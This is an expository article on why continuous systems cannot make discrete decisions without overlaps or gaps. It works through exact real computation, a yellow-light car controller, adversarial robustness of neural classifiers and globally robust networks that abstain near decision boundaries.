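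Suppose x is 0.004. The approximations 0.012 and −0.003 are both legitimate, because each is within 0.01 of x, but the first gives the answer "positive" and the second gives "not positive". Both answers meet the specification. If x is 0.02, every legitimate approximation lies between 0.01 and 0.03, so the answer is always "positive".

### Where the nondeterminism comes from

The program follows the same fixed steps each time, without randomness, so if it receives 0.012 again, it answers "positive" again. Its answer for a given number can vary only because that number has many legitimate approximations.

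Sherman and colleagues illustrate this with two programs that both represent the number 0. Given a tolerance, one always returns 0 as its approximation, and the other returns half the tolerance. In the comparison above, the first program leads to "not positive", while the second returns 0.005 and leads to "positive". Because the two answers have no stated probabilities, a safety proof has to cover both.

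A program can also make the tolerant comparison by running two partial tests side by side, "x is below 0.01" and "x is above −0.01", and using whichever succeeds. Either test may run forever at its own boundary, but the boundaries are 0.02 apart, so no number makes both tests hang. At exactly 0.01, for example, the first test never finishes but the second does. Clerical, the language described in *An Imperative Language for Verified Exact Real-Number Computation*, has a statement that works this way. As Konečný and colleagues point out, which test finishes first may depend on the approximations that represent the number.

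The overlap also limits how long the comparison takes. *Algorithmic Cost in Exact Real Computation* (Hyun, Thies and Ziegler, 2026) assigns a cost to each basic operation on exact real numbers. For a number close to zero, the cost of finding its sign is roughly the number of zeros after its binary point, so the cost grows without limit as the number approaches zero. The cost of choosing between several tests is only that of the lowest-cost test that succeeds. In the tolerant comparison, x is a distance ε − x below one boundary and x + ε above the other. These distances add up to 2ε, so at least one is ε or more. With ε at 0.01, about seven binary digits after the point are enough to settle one of the tests, however close x is to zero.

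This time limit does not contradict Buridan's Principle, which also covers decisions with an overlap, such as the ass's choice between two bales when either is acceptable. The limit applies to a program that receives its approximations as finished fractions, and the circuit that produces those fractions may still fail to settle in time.

### Cases that overlap or leave gaps

Programmers usually want to attach an action to each answer, and many languages offer pattern matching for this. The programmer lists cases, each with a pattern and the code to run when the input fits it. The program normally tries the cases in order and takes the first that fits. This can fail with exact real numbers. If the first case is "x is below 0.01" and x is exactly 0.01, the program never gets to the second case.

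Sherman and colleagues designed a form of pattern matching in which each pattern describes an open region of the input space, and the regions may overlap or leave gaps. They prove exactly when such a match is total and when it is deterministic:

- It is total if the patterns together cover the whole input space.
- It is deterministic if no two patterns overlap and each pattern fits an input in at most one way.

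The last requirement matters when the code uses a value taken from the pattern. For example, the pattern y², where y is any nonzero number, fits the input 4 with y = 2 and with y = −2. Code that returns y could return either number, even if this is the only case.

By the theorem, a match on the real line can be both total and deterministic only if one case applies to every input and the others never apply.

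Overlapping cases sometimes produce a single result. A Clerical program for the absolute value of x, accurate to within 1/64, may return −x if x is below 1/128, and may return x if x is above −1/128. For x = 0.004 both cases apply, so the program may return −0.004 or 0.004, both within 1/64 of the correct value. As the program repeats this with finer accuracy, the results approach the same limit whichever case it uses. Sherman and colleagues mention multiplication as another function that can be built from overlapping cases that agree where they overlap. This is possible because absolute value and multiplication are continuous. "Brake" and "go" have no common limit, so the output still depends on which case the program uses.

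Sherman and colleagues also define "and", "or" and "not" for these decisions. Combining total decisions gives a total decision, and the same holds for deterministic ones. But when decisions are nondeterministic, "A or not A" is not always true. In the overlap, a program may evaluate A twice, getting "no" the first time and "yes" the second. "Not A" is then also "no", and so is the whole statement. Similarly, two parts of a system that make the same comparison separately can disagree even though both answers are acceptable. The spacecraft with two synchronisers, described earlier, failed because of a disagreement like this. A system can avoid this by making the decision once and passing the answer to every part that needs it.

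The same logic can handle statements about every point of a closed interval. Given a continuous function f and a tolerance ε, one of their programs either reports that f is never zero on the interval or finds a point where f is within ε of zero. Suppose f is the gap in metres between a vehicle and an obstacle at each moment of a planned manoeuvre, and ε is 0.01. If the smallest gap is 4 millimetres, both reports are true and the program may give either. If the gap closes completely, the program can give only the second.

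### The car at the yellow light

The main example in the 2018 paper is an autonomous car approaching a traffic light that has just turned yellow. The light will turn red T seconds later, and the car must then be outside the junction. The car's position x is 0 at the start of the junction, negative before it, and w at the end. Its speed v is above zero and below a maximum v_max. When the light turns yellow, the car chooses a constant acceleration between a_min, which is negative, and a_max. If it brakes to a halt, it stays there.

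The theorem applies even though acceleration is continuous, because the safe outcomes form two separate groups, with the car either before the junction or past it when the light turns red. Suppose the acceleration depended continuously on x and v and always led to a safe outcome. The car's position when the light turns red would then also depend continuously on x and v, and so would the answer to "before or past?". That answer is a discrete decision, and the possible combinations of x and v form a connected space, so the answer would be the same for every car. But a car far enough away cannot get through the junction in time, and a car that has already passed it cannot go back. Therefore, no continuous choice of acceleration is always safe.

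The nondeterministic solution uses two formulas. With a buffer distance ε above zero, they are

a_go(x, v) = max(0, 2(w + ε − x − vT)/T²)

a_stop(x, v) = v²/(2(x + ε)).

A car with constant acceleration a travels vT + aT²/2 in T seconds. Setting its final position to w + ε and solving for a gives the first formula. The maximum with 0 means that a car that will clear the junction at its present speed keeps that speed. The second formula gives the braking needed to stop at −ε, just before the junction, and follows from the stopping distance being v² divided by twice the deceleration. The result is negative because x + ε is negative for a car that has not yet reached −ε.

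The program is a pattern match with two overlapping cases. If a_go is below a_max, the car may go with acceleration a_go. If a_stop is above a_min, it may stop with acceleration a_stop.

As printed, the second case is wrong because its condition also holds for a car that has passed the stopping point, where a_stop is positive. With the values used below, a_stop is 0.33 m/s² for a car half a metre into the junction and moving at 1 metre per second. A car that used this value would speed up and be about 7 metres into the junction when the light turned red. Requiring x to be below −ε in the second case fixes this. Sherman and colleagues present the program as an outline and say that a formal proof would still have to check the output of each branch.

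Suppose the yellow light lasts 4 seconds, the junction is 15 metres long and the buffer is 1 metre. The car is moving at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), and its acceleration can be anywhere between −6 and 3 m/s².

| Distance before the junction | a_go (m/s²) | a_stop (m/s²) | Safe options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 5.75 | −1.26 | Stop only |
| 40 m | 0 | −2.88 | Go or stop |
| 10 m | 0 | −12.5 | Go only |

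If a car is 40 metres away and keeps its speed, it is 5 metres past the far side of the junction when the light turns red. If it brakes instead, it is 3 metres short of the junction at that moment and stops about a second later, 1 metre short. A compromise is dangerous, because a car that brakes half as hard is 8.5 metres into the junction when the light turns red.

Two controllers that decide separately can cause the same problem. Suppose the car is 60 metres away and needs an acceleration of 2 m/s² to go or −1.91 m/s² to stop. If the engine controller chooses "go" and the brake controller chooses "stop", the two accelerations almost cancel, and the car enters the junction just before the light turns red.

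### When the two cases cover every situation

At 15 metres per second, stopping works from more than 19.75 metres away, and going works from less than 68 metres away. Every distance therefore allows at least one of them, and the distances in between allow both. For the program to be total, this must hold at every permitted speed. Sherman and colleagues give two conditions that together guarantee it:

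w + 2ε ≤ ½·a_max·T²

v_max < −a_min·(T + √(T² − 2(½·a_max·T² − w − 2ε)/a_min)).

The first condition is that a barely moving car just too close to stop before the buffer can accelerate across the whole junction in time. In the example, the left side is 17 metres and the right side is 24, so the condition holds.

The second condition limits the car's speed. With the example's values, a car travelling at speed v can stop if it is more than 1 + v²/12 metres away, and it can go if it is less than 8 + 4v metres away. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance from which the car can get through grows only linearly. Above 49.7 metres per second, or about 179 kilometres per hour, some cars are therefore too close to stop and too far away to get through. Below that speed, every car has at least one safe option.

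The guarantee covers only the car's position when the light turns red, and not speed limits, for instance. A car 67 metres away is allowed to go, but it reaches 26.5 metres per second, or 95 kilometres per hour. If the limit were 15 metres per second, a car already at that speed could go only from 44 metres or less, and the overlap would shrink to the distances between 19.75 and 44 metres.

### How wide the overlap must be

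A program that can request ever finer approximations can work with any overlap, however narrow. A sensor has a fixed accuracy, so it needs an overlap of some minimum width. Suppose the car measures its speed exactly, but its distance reading may be wrong by up to e metres in either direction. It can go if the reading is below the midpoint of the overlap and stop otherwise, which is always safe if the overlap is wider than 2e. With a narrower overlap, a distance at which only going is safe and a distance at which only stopping is safe can give the same reading, so no rule based on the reading is safe at both.

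With a 4-second yellow light and a speed of 15 metres per second, the overlap is 48 metres wide, so even a poor sensor is good enough to choose between going and stopping. If the yellow light lasts only 2 seconds, a car can safely go from less than 20 metres away and safely stop from more than 19.75, so the overlap is 25 centimetres wide. A sensor accurate to 10 centimetres is still good enough, but one accurate to 20 centimetres is not, because it could give the same reading of 19.9 metres for cars at 19.7 and 20.05 metres. The first car can only go safely, and the second can only stop safely. If the yellow light lasts 1.9 seconds, the overlap disappears, and a car between 17.9 and 19.75 metres away has no safe option, whatever method is used to decide.

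The overlap can also become narrow at high speed. With the original 4-second light, it is about 34 metres wide at 40 metres per second, but only 39 centimetres at 49.6. The conditions for covering hold at both speeds, but an engineer with a real sensor would have to set the maximum speed well below the theoretical limit of 49.7 metres per second.

A car that chooses a safe option can still be unsafe if it then calculates the wrong acceleration. When a car accelerates to get through, an error in the distance reading shifts its final position by the same amount, and an error in the speed reading shifts it by T times that error. The buffer must be at least as large as the two shifts combined. With a buffer of 1 metre, a 4-second light and a distance error of up to 10 centimetres, the speed reading must be accurate to within about 0.22 metres per second.

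### Nondeterminism in programming languages

Others had used nondeterminism in this way before Sherman and colleagues, who cite two examples. Marcial-Romero and Escardó published a language with nondeterministic tests on real numbers in 2007, and Müller described an operation for choosing among partial tests in 2009. *Semantics, Specification Logic, and Hoare Logic of Exact Real Computation* (2016) defined a language with partial comparisons, in which an expression can have several possible values. The 2018 paper by Sherman and colleagues added a single account of partiality and nondeterminism, along with the new form of pattern matching. Its examples run in a modified version of Marshall, an existing language for exact real arithmetic.

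Later work has concentrated on proving such programs correct and estimating how long they take. Konečný and colleagues use Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In their system, a user proves that for every suitable input x there is an output y with the required property. The system then extracts a program that finds such a y, which may vary between runs. In their experiments, the extracted programs used about as much time and memory as programs written by hand. The proofs assume that the underlying software library performs basic operations on real numbers correctly.

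In Clerical, by contrast, the programmer writes the program first and then proves it correct. The rules for total correctness require every possible run to finish and meet the specification, so a proof for the yellow-light program would have to cover both going and stopping. Because the tests in a list of cases run in parallel, at least one must be certain to succeed, but the others may run forever. The rules treat errors more strictly than tests that run forever, which produce no output. If a program tries to compute the limit of a sequence that does not converge as required, the whole program counts as faulty, even if another case would have succeeded, because the faulty calculation could produce wrong approximations before anyone discovers the problem.

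Hyun and colleagues analyse another discrete decision on the real line, rounding a real number to a nearby integer. The program may return any integer less than 1 away from the input. One method repeatedly subtracts 1, stopping if the remainder is below 1 and continuing if it is above ½. For an input of 3.7, the remainder after three subtractions is 0.7. Both tests succeed, so the program may stop and return 3 or continue and return 4. This method needs about a million steps for an input of a million. A faster method needs about twenty. It uses overlapping tests to find the binary digits one at a time, and allows −1 as a digit as well as 0 and 1.

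The faster method leads to a proof that a program built from partial and overlapping tests can calculate a real function in polynomial time if and only if a conventional computer can. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size and the number of digits required.

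## Does the theorem apply to trained neural networks?

Most trained image classifiers are total and deterministic. They give every image exactly one label, even an image of random noise, and they give the same image the same label each time. By the theorem, the label can depend continuously on the image only if every image gets the same label. Trained networks can give different images different labels because their output jumps, and the jump occurs in one step at the end of the calculation.

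### The last step of a classifier

A typical layer of a standard neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and replaces negative results with zero. These operations are continuous, so a long series of them is continuous too. Attention layers, a key component of language models, are also continuous, although there is no fixed limit on how fast their output can change. The last layer produces a score for each class, and the classifier outputs the class with the largest score. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that choosing the largest score makes the classifier discontinuous, because the output class changes abruptly when the input crosses a decision boundary.

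A very small network for the brake monitor shows the effect. Let x be the distance in metres. The network has one internal unit, h = max(0, x − 10), and two scores, 2 − 0.1h for "brake" and 0.1h for "go". Many networks also convert their scores into probabilities with a continuous formula called softmax, which gives the fourth column here:

| Distance x | Score for "brake" | Score for "go" | Probability of "go" | Answer |
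|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | brake |
| 19 m | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | brake |
| 20 m | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | tie |
| 21 m | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.55 | go |
| 100 m | −7 | 9 | above 0.99 | go |

The scores and the probability change only slightly between 19 and 21 metres, but the answer switches. At 20 metres the program must still return one answer, and a common rule is to take the first class in the list. If "brake" comes first, the network computes the threshold rule of "brake" at 20 metres or less and "go" above.

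Every two-class network of this kind has such a tie. The "go" score minus the "brake" score is a continuous function of the input. Here it is negative at 5 metres and positive at 100, so it must be zero somewhere in between. The same argument applies along any continuous path from an input of one class to an input of the other. In a space of images, the ties therefore form a barrier that every such path must cross. *Persistent Classification* (2024) describes this barrier, for two classes, as the set of inputs where both probabilities are exactly 0.5. With more classes, one can subtract the highest rival score from the score of the starting class. The result goes from positive to negative along the path, so the starting class must tie for first place somewhere.

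*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) proves the theorem for neural classifiers and concludes that no program can compute a non-constant classifier from approximations to an exact input. The paper then allows the output to be a set of labels. Any version of a non-constant classifier that is robust in the paper's sense must return more than one label for some input. In the paper's example, the classifier returns c₁ from −1 to 0 and c₂ above 0. Its most precise robust version returns the same labels except at 0, where it returns both. With only two classes, returning both is no more informative than giving no answer, so this is in effect a partial decision.

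The most precise version needs to return several labels only on the decision boundaries, which typically have zero volume. But it is not known in general whether a program can compute this version, so practical methods may return several labels over a wider region.

### Digital inputs are finite

One objection is that a real network receives discrete inputs, not points on a continuous line. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, stores each image as 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the number of possible images is finite, about 10 to the power 7,398. Each image is an isolated point, so every classifier on them is continuous, and the theorem about connected spaces does not apply.

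The fixed-margin version still applies if neighbouring values lie within the sensor's error. Suppose the monitor's distance sensor has 256 levels (8 bits), each representing half a metre, and its reading may be one level too high or too low. The earlier walk from 5 to 100 metres then runs from level 10 to level 200, and the answer must change on at least one step.

For the small network above, the change comes between levels 40 and 41:

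| True level | Possible readings | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 38, 39, 40 | brake |
| 40 | 39, 40, 41 | brake or go |
| 41 | 40, 41, 42 | brake or go |
| 42 | 41, 42, 43 | go |

The answer is unreliable at two of the 256 levels. No monitor that uses both answers can do better, because the levels on either side of a switch are always unreliable. If the error is three levels, six levels are unreliable. An engineer can find a switch in at most eight tests by repeatedly halving the range between a level that gives "brake" and one that gives "go".

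The same argument works for images. If every value may be wrong by one level, a chain of at most 255 steps joins any two CIFAR-10 images, since each step can move all 3,072 values one level closer to their targets. A classifier that uses more than one label must therefore give different labels to two images whose corresponding values differ by at most one level. Izza and Marques-Silva tested this on binarised neural networks with discretised inputs. In every experiment, they found two inputs that differed by the smallest possible change but received different answers.

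The network also computes with finite precision, so the higher-scoring class may change between neighbouring inputs without the two scores ever being exactly equal. The chain argument still holds because it uses only the network's answers.

However, a camera would never produce most of the images in such a chain. The image halfway between a photograph of a cat and one of a truck is a double exposure of the two. Some pair of neighbouring images in the chain must get different labels, but both could be blends of this kind.

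### Classes with a gap between them

The classifier mentioned earlier, which puts its jump in the gap between separated classes, is simple to construct. Let the classes be at least 2r apart, and for any input x let d₁ and d₂ be its distances from the nearest possible examples of classes 1 and 2. The score is

f(x) = (d₂ − d₁)/2r,

and the answer is class 1 if the score is positive and class 2 if it is negative.

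For an example of class 1, d₁ is 0 and d₂ is at least 2r, so the score is at least 1. Moving the input by a distance s changes d₁ and d₂ by at most s each, so the score changes by at most s/r and stays positive for any movement smaller than r. In the yard where obstacles are within 10 metres or more than 30 metres away, r is 10 metres and the jump is at 20 metres, where there are never any obstacles.

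*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports how far apart the classes are in four image collections. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two images is the largest difference between their corresponding pixel values. The attack size is the largest change that robustness experiments usually allow.

| Collection | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Half that distance |
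|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The last column shows the largest margin that a classifier could guarantee for every training image, and it exceeds the usual attack size in all four collections. For CIFAR-10, the margin is about 27 of the 255 levels, compared with the usual attack size of 8. The distances from test images to training images of other classes are slightly larger than the distances between training images of different classes.

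This evidence has limits. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 images, including one that appears twice with different labels, so no classifier can label both copies correctly. Restricted ImageNet also contains three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* describes such collections as "quite clean" and notes that they mostly lack images such as dogs that look like cats. As a collection grows, the smallest distance can only shrink or stay the same. Two images also count as far apart if just one value differs greatly, so shifting a photograph of a fence sideways by one pixel could produce a large distance without changing what the photograph shows.

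The result has nevertheless been used in safety arguments. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) assumes that inputs with different correct labels are at least 2r apart, and states that r is normally three to seven times the usual attack size. But that ratio is for 2r, the full distance between classes. The margin r is only about 1.5 times the attack size for SVHN and a little under four times for MNIST.

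Later work disagrees about whether classes are separated. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) assumes that they overlap. If a particular blurred image comes from a cat 70 per cent of the time and from a dog 30 per cent of the time, even the best classifier is wrong on that image 30 per cent of the time. Such overlap puts an upper limit on the robust accuracy that anyone can prove for a classifier, however well it is trained.

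Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, reply that people are usually both accurate and robust at recognising images, so a classifier with both properties should exist. They construct a problem in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes an exponential amount of data. In their experiments on datasets such as CIFAR-10, the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance. So even if there is a gap between the classes, training may not place the decision boundary in it.

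### Inputs that change gradually

All four collections consist of separate still images, and most of their classes are kinds of object. A gap between those classes is plausible because a truck does not gradually turn into a cat. A brake monitor, however, has to distinguish states that gradually turn into each other, such as an obstacle being far away and being near. The yard has a gap only as long as nothing moves between the two ranges, because a vehicle that drives from 30 metres to 10 metres from an obstacle passes through every distance in between.

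The vehicle's sensor may still skip some distances. At 15 metres per second, a sensor that takes ten readings per second takes one every 1.5 metres. If the supposed gap runs from 19.5 to 20.5 metres, about a third of approaches will produce no reading inside it, and the rest will produce one. Because the readings fall at different distances on each approach, over many approaches they occur at every distance.

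Cameras have the same problem, even though successive frames may differ greatly. Each pixel averages the light from a small area over a short exposure, so a small enough movement changes every value by less than one level. The images a camera could record during an approach therefore form a chain from "go" to "brake", and all of them are realistic, unlike the blends of cats and trucks. A pedestrian stepping off a pavement produces a similar chain from "beside the road" to "in the road".

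Studies that assume a gap between classes leave out ambiguous inputs. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026), a study of image classifiers, assumes a minimum distance between classes and acknowledges that this excludes images that could belong to two classes. Such images are common in a stream that changes gradually. A safety argument that relies on a gap between classes would therefore need measurements from the stream itself, including during transitions.

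An overlap region, where both answers are safe, can take the place of the missing gap. In the earlier example this region runs from 15 to 25 metres, so a classifier can jump from "brake" to "go" at 20 metres even though readings occur there. If a specification instead requires "brake" up to 20 metres and "go" immediately above, there is no margin, and training cannot create one.

### Adversarial examples

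An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. The theorem alone does not explain such examples, because it guarantees that a boundary exists but not that the boundary is close to typical inputs.

In trained image classifiers, the decision boundary is often extremely close to the input image. Brau and colleagues tested two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, scored the winning class 10.2 above the runner-up, but this lead disappeared at a Euclidean distance of about 0.07 from the image. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing about 320 of the image's 3,072 values by one level (1/255) each moves it that far. The second network, designed to limit how fast its scores can change, was guaranteed to keep the same decision within a distance of about 0.24.

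A large lead is therefore evidence of robustness only if we also know how fast the lead can shrink. If it can fall by at most K per unit of distance, a lead of M guarantees that the label stays the same within a distance of M/K. This guaranteed distance is never more than the distance to the boundary, but it can be less. For the small monitor network, K is 0.2 per metre. At 60 metres the lead is 8, which guarantees the label for 40 metres in either direction, exactly the distance to the boundary. At 5 metres the lead is 2, which guarantees the label for only 10 metres, although the boundary is 15 metres away.

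The boundary can be this close to an image without ordinary noise reaching it. If the boundary is almost flat and lies 0.07 away, a change aimed straight at it and spread evenly over all 3,072 values needs to alter each by about a third of a level. Random noise mostly moves the image parallel to the boundary, so it would have to alter each value by about 18 levels to cross even one time in six. Brau and colleagues likewise remark that adversarial changes rarely arise by chance unless they are large.

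These distances result from training. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) studies discontinuous classifiers in terms of the distance between inputs and the decision boundary. It argues that a classifier needs far more parameters to fit its training data and keep that data well away from the boundary than to fit the data alone. The theorem applies regardless of the number of parameters, so a larger network still has a boundary, although it can move that boundary away from the photographs it is likely to receive.

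### How robust are current classifiers?

Researchers measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and would still label correctly after any change up to a stated size. The test is demanding because many of the altered images "may not themselves be natural data samples", as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. Measuring robust accuracy exactly is usually impractical. Testing with attacks may give too high a figure, because an attack can miss a harmful change. Researchers can instead count the images with a mathematical guarantee, but this figure may be too low, since an image can lack a guarantee even when no allowed change would make the classifier mislabel it. The true figure lies between the two, as *LiST* (2026) explains.

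Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking based on a standard set of attacks. The newest model in it dates from 2024. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report some of the best guaranteed results, for networks with up to two billion parameters. These are the leading figures from both:

| Images | Permitted change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Method |
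|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels in every value | 93.6% | 75.3% | attacks |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 levels in every value | 75.1% | 44.8% | attacks |
| ImageNet | 4 levels in every value | 78.8% | 62.1% | attacks |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | guarantee |
| ImageNet | Euclidean distance 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | guarantee |
| ImageNet | Euclidean distance 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | guarantee |

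The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels moves it a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, roughly twelve times the 0.14 that the guarantee covers. At a distance of 0.42, the guaranteed figure for the same CIFAR-10 network falls to 55.8 per cent.

The best CIFAR-10 model in the ranking mislabels about 6 per cent of unaltered images, and attacks succeed on another 18 per cent. The theorem does not make these failures unavoidable. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* cites estimates that the lowest robust error any classifier could achieve on standard datasets is zero at the usual attack sizes. The shortfall on this benchmark comes from the limits of current learning methods.

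Improving robustness through scale alone appears to require far more computation. Brau and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 model that reached 74 per cent accuracy against attacks after training on 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its developers estimated that robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. Training with less computation gives weaker results. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a small network trained with a fast method reached 50.45 per cent accuracy against 8-level attacks. Without an added safeguard, the same method failed in about half of its runs.

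Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the most robust ImageNet model was 12.2 percentage points less accurate on these images than the best ordinary model. Some of that difference comes from network design. When he compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary ones of the same design, the robust models were 8.5 points less accurate on average.

Guarantees depend on correct software as well as correct mathematics. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and others found errors in a program that issues such guarantees. The program certified one model as robust on 98.42 per cent of the MNIST test images, but attacks within the certified distance succeeded more often than that figure allowed. One common source of error is the procedure that estimates how fast the scores can change. Its estimate rises towards the true value, so stopping early makes the estimate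 too low and the guaranteed margin too large.

General-purpose models that accept images have the same weakness. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that two openly available models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, answered questions about pictures less accurately when an attacker had altered the pictures. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate to begin with but lost less accuracy under attack, especially when the changes were larger.

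## Must a robust classifier abstain?

A trained classifier must switch from one label to another at some point, and near that point a small sensor error can change the label. A natural remedy is to have the classifier abstain there. The brake monitor might output "brake" below 19 metres, "go" above 21 metres, and "abstain" in between.

### Abstention is a third answer

"Abstain" is a discrete answer, like the "unsure" output considered earlier, so the theorem still applies. Lamport writes that abstaining "merely pushes the decision back one level". The monitor's output now jumps at 19 metres and at 21. A designer could add another output, "unsure whether to abstain", around each of these points, but each new zone has two edges. The number of jumps therefore doubles with each level, from one to two, then to four and eight.

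A partial decision avoids this regress because it gives no signal when it fails to decide, but this also means a controller cannot respond to the failure. An engineer could add a timer and treat a millisecond without output as "abstain", but that makes the lack of output a third answer. At some distances the answer will arrive almost exactly when the timer runs out, and the circuit that must determine which came first faces the arbiter problem again.

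Reported abstention is still useful because both the label and "abstain" can be acceptable near the edge of the abstention zone. Suppose that "brake" is wrong at 20 metres or more and "go" is wrong at 20 metres or less. Neither label is right at exactly 20 metres, so no program can satisfy this specification with labels alone. A monitor that can abstain requests one approximation of the distance, accurate to within 0.1 metres. It outputs "brake" if the approximation is below 19.9, "go" if it is above 20.1, and "abstain" otherwise.

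| True distance | Possible outputs |
|---|---|
| Below 19.8 m | brake |
| From 19.8 m to just under 20 m | brake or abstain |
| Exactly 20 m | abstain |
| From just over 20 m to 20.2 m | abstain or go |
| Above 20.2 m | go |

The program always finishes and never gives a wrong label. Sherman and colleagues would call this a total nondeterministic decision. "Abstain" overlaps with each label and covers the point outside both, so "brake" and "go" no longer have to overlap.

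### Globally robust networks

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson formalised this idea in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021). They call a classifier globally robust at distance e if any two inputs no more than e apart get the same output, unless at least one of them gets "abstain".

The fixed-margin theorem does not rule this out. The new requirement allows "brake" next to "abstain" and "abstain" next to "go", so the answer can change during the walk from 5 to 100 metres. Only a direct step from "brake" to "go" violates the requirement. A classifier that always abstains also meets it, so it matters how often a classifier answers.

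The network decides when to abstain by using limits on how fast its scores can change. Suppose the score of class i can change by at most Kᵢ per unit of distance, which is called a Lipschitz bound. If the input moves by a distance d, the leading class j loses at most Kⱼ·d and a rival i gains at most Kᵢ·d. The network therefore computes one additional score:

abstain score = the largest value, over all rivals i, of (score of i) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·d.

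The classifier then outputs the option with the highest score. If the leading class still scores highest, no other class can outscore it at any point within distance d of the input.

In the small monitor network from the previous section, each score changes by at most 0.1 per metre. If d is 2 metres, the abstain score is always 0.4 above the lower of the two class scores:

| Distance | Score for "brake" | Score for "go" | Score for "abstain" | Output |
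|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | brake |
| 17 m | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | brake |
| 19 m | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | abstain |
| 21 m | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 | abstain |
| 23 m | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 | go |

If ties count as abstentions, the monitor abstains on readings from 18 to 22 metres inclusive. Any "brake" reading is then more than 4 metres (twice d) from any "go" reading.

This doubling holds for every such network. If two inputs get different labels and are at most 2d apart, their midpoint is within d of both. Without the abstain option, the network would then have to give the midpoint both labels, which is impossible. A network therefore needs an abstain score calculated with d = e/2 to be globally robust at distance e.

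The method can abstain too often, because the scores may change more slowly than the bounds allow. The monitor's lead for "brake" never guarantees the label for more than 10 metres. If the designer set d to 12 metres, the monitor would therefore abstain even at 5 metres, although the boundary is 15 metres away. An exact check would avoid these unnecessary abstentions, but Brau and colleagues note that this check is NP-complete for common networks, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

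The usual bound for a deep network is the product of the most that each layer can stretch a distance. Leino and colleagues found that for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network this was about 12 million, too large to guarantee the network's label on any meaningful share of the test images. They therefore trained networks with "abstain" as an extra class that is never the correct answer, so that training penalised every abstention. The bound fell to about 16. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.7 to 77.0 per cent, but the network now gave a correct, guaranteed label to 58.4 per cent of them.

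The bound stays fixed after training, so abstention adds almost nothing to the running time. Leino and colleagues checked the whole CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images in 0.4 seconds, whereas an earlier certification method took about 42 minutes. This speed matters for a controller, which must receive the abstention in time to respond.

A network that does not abstain can still be wrong, because the guarantee is only that its label will not change within a certain distance of the input. Brau and colleagues point out that a confidently wrong network stays confidently wrong throughout that distance. The faulty certification program mentioned in the previous section was the reference implementation of this method.

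### Every path crosses a band of abstention

Leino and colleagues describe the region between two labels as a band at least e wide in which the classifier abstains. Every classifier that meets their definition must have this band, whatever its design or training.

Take any unbroken path of inputs from one labelled "brake" to one labelled "go". Let b be the point on the path where "go" begins. No point before b gets "go", but b itself does, or points arbitrarily soon after it do. Let a be the point where "brake" last occurs before b. No point between a and b gets "brake", but a itself does, or points arbitrarily soon before it do. Every point between a and b must therefore get "abstain".

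Any two inputs with different labels are more than e apart. Some "brake" inputs lie at or arbitrarily near a, and some inputs with another label lie at or arbitrarily near b, so a and b are at least e apart.

Digital readings give nearly the same result. If the readings are half a metre apart and e is 2 metres, the last "brake" reading and the first "go" reading must be at least 2.5 metres apart, so the four or more readings between them must all get "abstain".

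Whether this band causes trouble depends on the inputs. If the classes of still images are far enough apart, training can in principle place the whole band in the gap between them, and the classifier need never abstain on a realistic image. Leino and colleagues describe this as the ideal. There is no such gap when a vehicle approaches an obstacle, because the distance changes continuously. If the monitor above abstains from 18 to 22 metres, a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second spends about a quarter of a second in the band on every approach. At ten readings per second, the monitor will abstain two or three times. Better training cannot remove these abstentions, and a designer can narrow the band only by accepting a smaller e.

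### How much protection abstention adds

A classifier that may abstain can withstand errors roughly twice as large as one that must always choose a label. Suppose that true distances are always at most 18 metres or at least 22. A monitor with a single threshold at 20 gives the right label if the sensor error is less than 2 metres. A monitor that abstains on readings between 18 and 22 never gives the wrong label if the error is less than 4 metres, although it may give no label.

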